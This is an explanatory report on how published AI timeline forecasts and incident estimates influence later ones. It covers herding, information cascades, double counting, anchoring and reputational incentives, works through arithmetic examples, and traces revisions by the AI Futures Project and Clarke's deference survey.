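# How Published AI Forecasts and Incident Estimates Influence Later Ones

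## What it means for one forecast to influence another

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), or estimate how often it causes harm, have usually read earlier forecasts and estimates, so their own numbers may partly repeat them. A reader who treats ten published forecasts as ten independent opinions can therefore end up far more confident than the evidence allows. Economists have studied the same problem since the early 1990s, mostly among investors and stock analysts, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

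### The published numbers

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the main producers: surveys of AI researchers, forecasting websites, small teams of modellers, and groups such as Epoch AI and METR that measure trends in AI and extend them. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers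 without any AI.

An incident count is the number of AI-related harms or near-harms that a database records over a period. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) lists these counts for each year from 2012 to 2025, taken from the AI Incident Database through Stanford University's AI Index Report. The counts are probably too low because the database's editors work from public sources, and counts for past years can change as the editors add cases.

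An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by a measure of exposure, such as the number of users. The count and the rate can move in opposite directions when AI use is growing. Suppose a database recorded 200 incidents in a year with 500 million users and 300 the next year with 1 billion. The count rose by half, while the rate fell from 0.4 to 0.3 incidents per million users.

The median of a set of numbers is the middle one when they are sorted. Forecasters also use the word for one person's view, where a median date is the date that person thinks an AI milestone is as likely to come before as after. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The consensus is the average or median of the forecasts available at a given moment, which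 is what the next forecaster sees. An aggregate is a single estimate made by combining a set of forecasts.

The spread of a set of forecasts is how far apart they are, which is different from the uncertainty within each forecast. In late October 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people on the forecasting website Metaculus put the first general AI system at 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. That range describes the uncertainty in the combined forecast. If every forecaster published 2030 with a range of eight years, the spread between their dates would be zero.

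A forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome, so it can be calculated only after the question has resolved, meaning its answer is known. Metaculus users forecast that Italy's natural gas storage would be 54.7 percent full on 15 May 2026. It was 54.26 percent full, so the error was 0.44 percentage points. Forecasts are biased when their errors tend to fall in one direction, and noisy when the errors scatter in both. Averaging more forecasts reduces the noise but does not remove a shared bias. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that the general public, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) had all expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Averaging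 those groups' forecasts would have left much of the error in place.

Nobody can yet measure the error of forecasts of general AI. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Readers rely instead on agreement between forecasters, and how much evidence that agreement provides depends on how it came about.

### Three ways to arrive at 2029

Asha, Ben and Carla are three invented forecasters. At the start of March, each has a published median of 2032 for the same AI milestone, based on the same background evidence. By the end of the month, each has published a new median of 2029.

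If three forecasters, Asha, Ben and Carla, all move their forecasts to 2029, they may have copied one another. Asha may have worked through some new data and changed her forecast, after which Ben adopted her number and Carla adopted it from Ben. Or all three may have read the same test result, such as a new model's score on a hard benchmark (a standard test for AI models), without looking at each other's forecasts. Or each may have found something new: Asha in orders for computer chips, Ben in interviews with researchers, and Carla in an experiment of her own.

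The published numbers are identical in every case. The median moved from 2032 to 2029, and the spread was zero both times. If the milestone arrives in 2031, each forecaster's new date will be two years too early. A reader therefore cannot work out from these six dates alone which history produced them.

A reader who knew the history, though, should draw a different conclusion from each, and a little arithmetic shows how different. Suppose the old evidence pointed to 2032 with a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of six years. A new finding, taken alone, points to 2028 with a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, here weights each piece by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The new finding therefore gets three times the weight of the old evidence, and

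(2032 + 3 × 2028) / 4 = 2029.

If Ben and Carla copied, there is still only one new finding in the world, and the reader should stay at 2029. With three separate findings the reader should use them all:

(2032 + 9 × 2028) / 10 = 2028.4.

The right answer is then earlier than any date the forecasters published, because each allowed for only a third of the new evidence.

Relying on a shared test result has nearly the same effect as copying. If the test is misleading, adding more readers does not correct the error. But readers can misinterpret the test in different ways, and some of those mistakes cancel out. The middle row of the table assumes that a quarter of a finding's variance (its standard deviation squared) comes from the person interpreting it and the rest from the test.

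| What happened in March | New evidence behind the three forecasts | Date a reader should conclude | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Carla copied Asha | One finding | 2029.0 | 3.0 years |
| All three read one test result | One result, read three times | 2028.9 | 2.8 years |
| Each found something new | Three findings | 2028.4 | 1.9 years |

A reader who treats copied forecasts as separate findings is double counting, and will have the confidence shown in the bottom row with only the evidence for the top row. Even the confidence in the top row may be too high, since it assumes that Asha had found something. If she changed her forecast on a hunch, the reader's forecast should still be 2032. But Ben may have checked her reasoning before he adopted her date, in which case his forecast is slight evidence that her reasoning is sound.

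### Copying and shared evidence

In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, the economists Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) call copying "intentional" herding and a common response to the same information "spurious" herding. In their example of spurious herding, interest rates rise suddenly and many investors sell shares at about the same time. Each is reacting to public news and would have sold without seeing the others do it. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, similarly note that investors who rush into "hot" stocks may only be acting independently on related information.

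Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may be impossible to tell from data whether investors are imitating each other or reacting to the same news, because many factors can affect an investment decision and trading records don't show investors' motives. Their partial remedy is to adjust for public news and then check whether investors still make similar trades.

Influences on AI forecasters are easier to trace than influences on traders, since many AI forecasters explain in writing what changed their minds. Lifland and colleagues named a report by METR as the biggest single source of their November revision, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described other forecasters who changed their forecasts after the same report. These written reasons may be incomplete, however. Mowshowitz also thought that many of these people were making changes they should have made months earlier.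 If he is right, the report partly prompted them to act on older evidence.

The word "independent" can mislead for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues argue that the general shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. They then cite an "independent" European policy assessment "reviewing the same evidence" that also found general AI plausible by the 2030s. Separate authors who review the same evidence are like Asha, Ben and Carla with their one test result. RAND also published both the review and the assessment. Sarma and colleagues do acknowledge the risk in another chapter, noting that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated.

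### Influence and herding

Influence is any change that seeing earlier forecasts makes to a later one, whether or not the change is justified. It is hard to measure because we usually don't know what number the forecaster would have published without seeing them. Mowshowitz had plainly read the AI Futures Project's forecast, since he compared his own view directly with it. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under". An outsider cannot tell whether his number would have been even lower if he had not read the earlier forecast. A forecaster who repeats an earlier number may also have been influenced. If Carla's new work pointed to 2027 and she stayed at 2029 because the others were there, nothing in the published record would show it.

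Whether influence is a fault depends on the forecaster's private information, meaning anything she knows or has worked out that is not already in earlier published forecasts. Such information need not be secret. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that even when all the data are public, a person's judgement of how far to trust them is still private.

In a simpler version of the example, without the old evidence, Carla's own research points to 2031. She then sees Asha's forecast of 2029 and has good reason to think that Asha's evidence is separate from hers and equally strong. She should weight the two dates equally and publish 2030, which is a sensible way for Asha's forecast to influence hers. If she publishes 2029, she is herding, which means publishing a forecast closer to earlier forecasts than her information warrants. If she publishes 2032 to stand out, she is anti-herding, which means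 publishing one further from them than her information warrants.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, write this as a formula. If *y* is the forecaster's private estimate and *c* is the consensus, and their errors are independent, the best forecast is

*h* × *y* + (1 − *h*) × *c*,

where *h* is the precision of *y* divided by the precision of *y* and *c* together. Carla's *h* is one half. A real forecaster uses some other weight, *k*. When *k* is smaller than *h* she leans too heavily on the consensus, and when *k* is larger she leans too heavily on herself.

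Researchers disagree about how much of this to call herding. *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) applies the word to analysts who release forecasts similar to earlier ones even when their information does not justify it. Da and Huang apply it to any positive weight on other people's estimates, including the weight given by Bayes' rule, so Carla would be herding at 2030 as well. From here on, this report uses "herding" in Trueman's sense and "influence" for what Da and Huang call herding.

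Whether a result counts as herding can depend on whether the term is used in the broad or the narrow sense. Da and Huang studied forecasts of company earnings on Estimize, a website where users could look at other people's forecasts before entering their own. Their estimates imply that users who had not looked put about 1.7 times the best weight on their private information, and that users who had looked put about 1.2 times the best weight on it. (Users chose whether to look, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups.) Da and Huang call this drop consistent with herding, which is true in their broad sense because the users who looked put more weight on the consensus than the others did. But they still put less weight on it than they should have, so on average they were not herding in the narrow sense.

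### What a reader has to find out

Anyone using a set of published AI forecasts needs to know which forecasters drew on which others, and how strongly. This includes forecasters who used the same sources as well as those who copied each other's forecasts, since either can make three dates little more than one piece of evidence. Carla draws on Asha's forecast whether her own date is 2030 or 2029, and only how much she draws on it determines if she is being sensible or herding.

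Influence can make individual forecasters more accurate but their average forecast less accurate, so the two effects need to be considered separately. Da and Huang found that Estimize users who looked at other people's forecasts made smaller errors themselves, but the average forecast for a company was less accurate when more of its forecasters had looked.

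## Why forecasters move towards or away from earlier forecasts

Forecasters can learn from earlier forecasts, as the Estimize users seem to have done. But they also follow earlier numbers because they misjudge how much evidence supports those numbers, because they keep thinking of a number they have seen, or because agreeing helps their careers. Some have reasons to move away from earlier forecasts instead.

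### Learning from people who know more

Suppose Carla builds a model of AI progress that points to 2034, with a typical error of four years. The consensus is 2030, with a typical error of two years, and its errors are independent of hers. The precisions are 1/16 and 1/4, so the best weight on her own estimate is

(1/16) / (1/16 + 1/4) = 0.2,

and she should publish 0.2 × 2034 + 0.8 × 2030 = 2030.8. Her typical error falls to about 1.8 years, less than half of what her model would have given her alone.

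If Carla's model shares some evidence with the consensus, their errors will be correlated and her estimate should get even less weight. The best weight falls from 20 percent to 12.5 percent at a correlation of 0.25. It falls to zero at 0.5, because her estimate is then in effect the consensus plus noise.

All this requires Carla to know how accurate she and the others are. Nobody knows that for forecasts about general AI, so two honest people could reasonably choose quite different weights.

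If forecasters publish one after another, each with equally good private information and able to read every earlier forecast, the second should give her own information a weight of one half, the third one third and the tenth one tenth. The published date therefore stabilizes even though new information keeps arriving at the same rate. Eyster and Rabin (2010) point out in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* that each forecaster needs to read only the latest forecast, because it already incorporates all the earlier ones.

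If forecasters learn correctly from new evidence, nobody can predict the direction of their next revision. If readers could tell that the consensus was about to move from 2030 to 2028, forecasters should already have moved it. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a reason to suspect that forecasters are not learning correctly, although a series of real surprises can produce the same pattern.

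Other people's conclusions can help even when they are based on no new information. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues gave some participants a public data set, and gave others the same data and showed them what people had previously chosen. Those who could imitate earlier choices made the best choice more often. An AI forecaster who has already read a METR report may also benefit from seeing what another team concluded from it, perhaps because that team noticed something she missed.

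### How a third person can stop using her own information

Sensible learning from others can also stop information from spreading. In 1992, Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this with models in which people choose in turn and see earlier choices but not the information behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work that followed and gives a version of the model simple enough to work through by hand.

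Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla must each publicly predict whether an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of 2028. Yes and no are equally likely at the start. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, and the clues are independent.

Asha has only her own clue, so she announces the answer it suggests, and everyone who hears her can infer the clue. Suppose she says yes. If Ben's clue also suggests yes, he says yes. If it suggests no, the two clues cancel out, and he says no because the model assumes that a person facing a tie follows his own clue. The others can therefore infer Ben's clue too.

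If both have said yes, the probability of yes is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 84.5 percent.

If Carla's clue points to no, it cancels one of the earlier clues and leaves her 70 percent confident in yes, so she says yes. She would give the same answer if her clue pointed to yes, but with 92.7 percent confidence.

Dev, who comes fourth, therefore learns nothing from Carla's answer. He has heard three people say yes but can infer only two clues, so he is in the same position as Carla was. He says yes whatever his own clue is, and so does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which each person follows the earlier choices and ignores their own information.

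If Asha and Ben disagree, their clues cancel and Carla is in the position Asha was in. But each pair has a 58 percent chance of agreeing, so there is a 93 percent chance that a cascade has begun by the time six people have answered. On average, the crowd's answer depends on the clues of about three and a half people. The cascade is wrong 15.5 percent of the time, however many people join it, whereas a majority vote among 25 people who had not heard one another would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. The result also depends on the order of the clues, since yes, yes, no, no makes everyone say yes and the reverse order makes everyone say no.

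Yes really is Carla's best answer, so she is not herding in Trueman's sense. But the people after her are worse off because they don't learn about her clue.

A cascade looks like solid agreement, but a little new evidence can break it. If someone publishes contrary evidence as strong as a single clue, the probability drops from 84.5 to 70 percent, and the next person whose clue points to no will say no. Forecasters in a cascade could therefore change their minds suddenly. The burst of revisions after METR's report looks a little like this, though an important report would cause a burst even without a cascade.

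### Why a date reveals more than a yes

Most published AI forecasts are dates or probabilities, which makes a full cascade harder to start. If Asha and Ben have published 70 and 84.5 percent, Carla will publish 70 percent if her clue points to no and 92.7 percent if it points to yes. Dev can work out her clue from her number and combine it with his own. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when people choose from a continuous range, and a small change in belief produces a small change in their choice, those who choose late should end up close to the truth.

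Rounding can undo this. The ninth person in a line of equally well-informed forecasters should move the published date by a ninth of the distance to her own estimate. If the consensus is 2030 and her own work points to 2034, she should publish 2030.4. If she forecasts in whole years, she will publish 2030 again, and nobody will learn what her work found. A scale that stops early has the same effect. On a probability scale that ended at 75 percent, everyone with a higher belief would publish 75, and later readers could not tell them apart. Rewards also matter, and Banerjee's model produced wrong cascades on a continuous scale because only an exactly right choice earned anything, so people had no reason to adjust their answers slightly.

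Some judgements about AI are yes-or-no, such as whether a system has reached a milestone or whether an event belongs in an incident database. A cascade could start more easily in these cases if the people deciding can see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Written reasons are a good protection, because a forecaster who explains which evidence changed her mind gives later forecasters that evidence, and the cascade in the model depends on their not having it.

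Seeing other forecasts can also discourage people from doing any research. *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* (Curty and Marsili, 2006) modelled forecasters who either looked for information or copied the majority among 11 others. In the main example, those who looked for information were right 55 percent of the time. When few people copied, the copiers were right more often than the researchers. That gave more people a reason to copy, until nearly everyone did. The whole population was then wrong about 45 percent of the time, as often as a single researcher. In a version with numerical forecasts, forecasters agreed with one another five to ten times more closely than with the outcome.

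Copying an earlier AI timeline is tempting because building a forecasting model can take months, while repeating a published median takes a minute. But serious AI forecasters do some research and some copying, so a theoretical model in which people must choose between the two doesn't fit them well. It probably better fits the many people who repeat a timeline in passing, in a talk or a policy paper.

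### Counting the same evidence several times

The forecasters described so far understand how the earlier numbers came about. Eyster and Rabin worked out what happens when forecasters don't think this through. Their "naive" forecaster assumes that each earlier forecast reflects only its author's private information, so she treats them all as separate evidence. She therefore counts some information more than once, and the error compounds as more forecasts are made.

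Suppose Asha's and Ben's clues point to yes, while those of Carla, Dev and a fifth forecaster, Ella, point to no. The table shows what each forecaster announces when they can say only yes or no, and the probabilities they would publish if they reasoned correctly or naively.

| Forecaster | Private clue | Yes-or-no answer | Probability of yes, counting each clue once | Probability of yes, if naive |
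|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Carla | No | Yes | 70% | 84.5% |
| Dev | No | Yes | 50% | 96.7% |
| Ella | No | Yes | 30% | 99.9% |

Naive Carla counts Asha's clue twice, once from Asha's forecast and once from Ben's. Dev counts it four times, Ella eight times, and a tenth person would count it 256 times. Ella ends up almost certain the answer is yes, even though most of the clues point to no.

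Naive forecasters can become very sure of a wrong answer, which is much worse than an ordinary cascade, where people agree without being very sure. Eyster and Rabin show that when both answers start out equally likely, people who reason correctly can be 99 percent sure of the wrong answer in at most about 1 percent of cases, but this limit doesn't apply to naive people. In one simulation, people published exact probabilities and some of them received very strong private evidence. The tenth naive forecaster gave the true answer a chance of 5 percent or less in 11 percent of runs, compared with 0.2 percent for forecasters who reasoned correctly.

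If forecasters infer naively, published probabilities above 50 percent should tend to keep rising and those below it to keep falling, because each new forecaster counts the old evidence again. Eyster and Rabin also argued that naive forecasters always end up certain, whether or not they are right. Sánchez Peña (2026), in an *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found a gap in that proof and repaired it, reaching the same conclusion.

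AI forecasters don't publish one at a time, which makes it harder to reason correctly from earlier forecasts. Suppose Asha publishes a forecast of 2029. Ben and Carla both read it, and each finds separate, equally good evidence for 2033, so each publishes the halfway date of 2031. Dev has no evidence of his own. If he averages the three published dates, he gets 2030.3. But Ben's and Carla's dates each give half their weight to Asha's forecast. Once Dev removes her influence from them, he has one piece of evidence for 2029 and two for 2033, which average to 2031.7, later than any published date. To get 2031.7 from the published dates, he has to give Asha's a negative weight. Economists call this anti-imitation, and few people would do it instinctively.

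Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested whether people can avoid double-counting information when they learn from earlier estimates. They gave each participant a private whole number and asked for the sum of that number and all the private numbers given to earlier participants. When people moved one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the latest entry, and 75 percent did so. In another version, people moved four at a time. Participants in the third group then had to add up the second group's four entries, subtract three times the first group's total because each entry should already include it, and add their own number. They made some subtraction of this kind about 35 percent of the time, and participants in later groups did so about 10 percent of the time. The errors grew so large that people would on average have earned more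 by ignoring everyone else.

An experiment closer to real forecasting gave nearly the opposite result. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2018) asked people in turn to state the probability that an item was worth 100 units rather than zero, using private signals that were right about 70 percent of the time. Participants gave earlier people's signals about half the weight they deserved, with no extra weight for the earliest ones. They used their own signals correctly, as did a separate group who saw all their signals directly. This suggests that participants could handle the statistics but did not trust other people to do so.

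Angrisani and colleagues suggest that adding up whole numbers is an easier task, so people can more readily trust that those before them did it correctly. Forecasting AI is harder than either task, so forecasters with their own models may tend to mistrust earlier forecasts, as Estimize users did when they overweighted their private information even after seeing other forecasts. Naive inference seems a bigger danger for someone who reads five timelines at once, perhaps for a policy brief, without knowing which forecasters had read the others' work.

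### The pull of a number

Anchoring happens when seeing a number pulls a person's estimate towards it, whatever the number's value as evidence. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

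*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 measurements and finds a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect was weaker or absent for random numbers like those on the wheel. Rewards for accuracy also seemed to weaken it, but *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that they made little or no difference. In that experiment, the effect was stronger for extreme numbers and weaker for numbers that were less informative about the answer.

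Anchoring is hard to separate from learning because an earlier AI forecast is relevant evidence and should move a reader somewhat. Only the excess movement is anchoring. If Carla ought to publish 2030.8 but publishes 2030.2, the difference might come from anchoring, or she might overestimate the accuracy of the consensus. Anchoring is easier to identify when the earlier number has little evidence behind it. The year in a survey question ("Will this happen by 2030?") might pull answers towards it, and a reader who rejects most of the argument of *AI 2027* might still start from the year in its title and adjust too little. A forecaster might also anchor on her own previous date, in which case her revisions would be too small and would keep going in the same direction.

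Evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people from anchoring. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports that earlier studies had variously found experts less affected than novices, equally affected, or more affected. In the paper's own two preregistered experiments, with 567 participants in total, people trained in a perceptual estimation task anchored less than those who weren't. In the larger metastudy, people who felt they knew more about the subject also anchored less. Palo Alto University's summary of a meta-analysis of legal decisions, such as those of judges and juries, reports clear anchoring overall but only preliminary evidence that legal expertise changes the size of the effect.

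I would not rely on these results for AI timelines. Experimenters can train people on a perceptual task because they know the right answers, but nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting when general AI will arrive. Knowing a lot about how AI systems work is also a different skill from predicting when they will reach a milestone.

### Reputation

A forecaster may also know what forecast her information supports and still publish a different one. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market can do best by copying other managers and ignoring valuable information of their own. The key assumption, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, is that able people receive information about the same truth, while the rest receive unrelated noise. Able people therefore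 tend to agree with one another, so agreeing with others makes a person look able.

A small example gives a sense of how strong this can be. Suppose half of all forecasters are able. The able ones all receive the same clue, which is right 80 percent of the time, and the others in effect toss a coin. Asha and Carla each publish a yes-or-no forecast, and readers, who take both forecasts as honest, later learn the outcome. By Bayes' rule, this is the chance readers should then give to Carla being able:

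| | Asha was right | Asha was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carla was right | 65% | 53% |
| Carla was wrong | 13% | 46% |

Carla's reputation barely suffers if she and Asha are both wrong, but it is ruined if she alone is wrong. If she cares only about looking competent, she should contradict Asha only when she is at least 88 percent sure that Asha is wrong. This incentive to agree would weaken if readers suspected her of copying, because her agreement would then be little evidence of her ability.

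Ottaviani and Sørensen argue in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) that a forecaster whose audience expects honesty has a reason to move her forecast towards what everyone already believed, because an unusual forecast is more likely to turn out badly wrong. Once the audience understands this incentive, the bias disappears, but forecasts become less precise. A vague date such as "the early 2030s" might therefore reflect a forecaster's caution about her career as well as her uncertainty about AI.

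*How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (Gualdi and De Martino, 2009) cites an estimate that about 75 percent of stock analysts herd and 10 percent anti-herd. Company earnings come out every quarter, but a forecast of general AI may take decades to resolve. Until then, an audience can't check who was right, and agreement with respected people is one of the few signs of competence it has. Such agreement would matter most to someone whose job depends on seeming sensible, such as a government adviser, and much less to someone forecasting under a pseudonym. The resulting dates would lie closer together than the forecasters' private views, and might spread out more if the same people could answer anonymously.

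### Prizes for standing out

Contests can push forecasts apart, an effect called anti-herding, even when no forecaster has private information. Suppose a prize goes to whoever names the closest year, and ties share it. Ten forecasters have the same evidence, and all think 2030 is the best single guess but put a 40 percent chance on a later year. If all ten publish 2030, each is sure of a tenth of the prize. If one publishes 2031 instead, she has a 40 percent chance of the whole prize, so her expected winnings are four times as large.

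Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled employers who reward forecasters for accuracy and also for the publicity that comes with being right. In the model, forecasters with identical information deliberately publish different forecasts. Those whose pay depends most on publicity stray furthest from the consensus, and the economists found support for this in two decades of American growth forecasts.

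*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that a forecaster who wants to outdo another should typically exaggerate probabilities towards zero or one, so competition can make good forecasters look overconfident. Suppose Ben honestly publishes 90 percent for some event, and Asha agrees with him but wants to beat his score. She can publish 95 percent and score better than him if the event happens, which both think is 90 percent likely. Under the common scoring rule that penalizes the square of the error, her expected penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.0925, so she has made her forecast slightly worse in order to win more often.

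AI forecasters compete in explicit contests and, more loosely, for attention. Gualdi and De Martino note that stock prices tend to react more strongly to forecasts that differ from the consensus. Similarly, a startling date for an AI milestone probably attracts more readers than a familiar one. A forecaster whose early date proves right can expect credit for years, while people may soon forget the many early dates that prove wrong. Where this incentive is strong, published dates will differ more than the evidence behind them does.

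A forecaster with two audiences can feel pressure both to agree with earlier forecasts and to depart from them. For example, a researcher might want to agree with her colleagues but surprise the public. If many researchers felt this way, forecasts would cluster tightly within each research community and differ widely between communities. The same pattern could also arise because the communities had read different evidence.

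## Tracing which AI timelines drew on earlier ones

People who publish AI timelines often link to data, name other forecasters and thank whoever read their drafts. A reader can use these details to map who relied on whom, and then count how many separate pieces of evidence a set of forecasts contains.

### How to draw the map

Tracing which AI timelines drew on earlier ones starts with a table that has one row for each forecast. Each row includes the publication date, the exact milestone, the data the forecaster used and the other forecasts they cited.

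Publication dates rule out some links between forecasts, but fewer than one might expect, because forecasters show each other drafts. On 6 November 2026, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed what a new METR report meant for timelines and thanked Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments. Four days later, Kokotajlo and Lifland published a revision of their own timelines with the AI Futures Project. Either publication could have influenced the other, so the list should include acknowledgements too.

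The milestone matters because forecasts can give the same year for different events. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a company's software engineers, was November 2027. In November he forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Recording only the year would hide that his timeline had shortened. Lifland and colleagues explain that he had previously given the harder milestone only even odds of arriving before 2029.

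The list should also include what kind of number each forecast is. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* in the single year they thought most likely, but their medians were somewhat later, so quoting 2027 as their median changes the forecast.

The next step is to mark each input as evidence, such as a benchmark result, or opinion, such as another forecaster's median. Some inputs are harder to classify. In one Anthropic survey, for example, staff estimated how much AI sped up their own work. Their answers are good evidence of what they believe, but each is an opinion about productivity. METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

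The next step is to draw an arrow from each input to the forecast that used it. A citation alone does not justify an arrow. For example, in December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median for general AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The project cited the survey to explain why it wanted to make its own forecast, so the survey had little influence on the dates in that forecast.

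The final step is to trace the arrows back to the roots, which are the inputs that don't come from anything else on the map. A root may be a measurement, an original analysis or someone's own judgement. The number of roots is a first estimate of how many separate pieces of information the forecasters have between them.

How far back to trace a forecast's sources depends on which error the reader is worried about. Suppose two forecasters use different graphs, both based on one company's internal records. The graphs count as separate sources if the worry is that someone misread a graph, but as one source if the worry is that the records are misleading.

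The count of independent timelines is more likely to be too high than too low, because forecasters don't mention everything that influenced them, such as a number they heard in conversation.

### Whom forecasters followed in 2022

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Clarke suspected that few of the people who stated AI timelines had worked out their own views. If so, he argued, people were treating one another's dates as independent when all their information came from the same few people (he used ten as an illustration). He expected this to make people overconfident and to lead groups to converge on similar dates just because their members talked to each other.

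Evan Gaensbauer, replying to Clarke, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon reach a certain level of ability, though he no longer remembered which. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. He talked to a couple of those people, who had also heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis's forecast came true about a year later. But the dozen forecasts largely repeated his, so hearing them all should have made a listener no more confident than hearing him alone.

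Another commenter, Emrik, warned that someone who hears a technical argument that AI is a certain number of years away may think she is weighing the argument when she is really trusting the speaker. This makes it harder to label the inputs to her forecast as evidence or opinion. One check is to ask whether she would have changed her forecast if a stranger had given her the same argument.

Clarke also asked people in a survey whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. He advertised the survey on a forum, and anyone could answer. The 91 respondents were users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk.

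In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported that respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra when asked whom they deferred to. Those who named themselves meant their independent impressions, or what they would believe without giving weight to other people's opinions. Cotra's 2020 report had estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain and reached a median of 2050. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the general picture.

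Clarke then grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. He put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, three of the five most-named people, in one cluster, which he named after the funder Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky and the research institute MIRI made up another, and Kokotajlo was in a cluster alone. A respondent who followed Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky might have thought she was consulting three independent experts, although they shared much of their reasoning.

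The respondents were self-selected, so they may not have been typical even of forum users. The survey did not measure how much weight they gave each person, and its central distinction was vague. Someone who spends half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model could call the result her own view or Cotra's, and different respondents probably drew the line in different places. Clarke also suspected that some people claimed independent views because having them is "cool", and that some of the less popular sources were themselves deferring to the popular ones. Both would make actual deference greater than the survey found.

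These answers are now out of date. Kokotajlo and Cotra still publish widely read forecasts, but measurements from METR, where Cotra works, have become a more important source than any one person's median forecast.

### Four revisions by the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a good subject for tracing because its forecasters publish their reasons each time they change their timelines. The table gives the medians of the project's two most regular forecasters for the Automated Coder, except in the last row.

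| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What mainly moved the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | Changes to their own model |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | METR's time horizons and new AI models |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher | 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher | METR's report on Anthropic |

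In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. The forecasters wrote that these modelling changes had shifted their views more than any new evidence had.

The new model relied heavily on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The new model extends the trend in time horizons and combines it with a guess about the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The December forecast therefore depended on time horizons, even though they were not the reason it changed. Inputs that changed can explain why a forecast moved, but judging how much evidence it contains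 requires looking at all its inputs.

Two people who use the same model are also not two independent sources, although each can add judgement. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030. He moved it to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo felt that AI was closer than the model implied, but mostly went with the model. The AI Futures Project publishes the model's output beside a final view, so readers can see some of this judgement separately.

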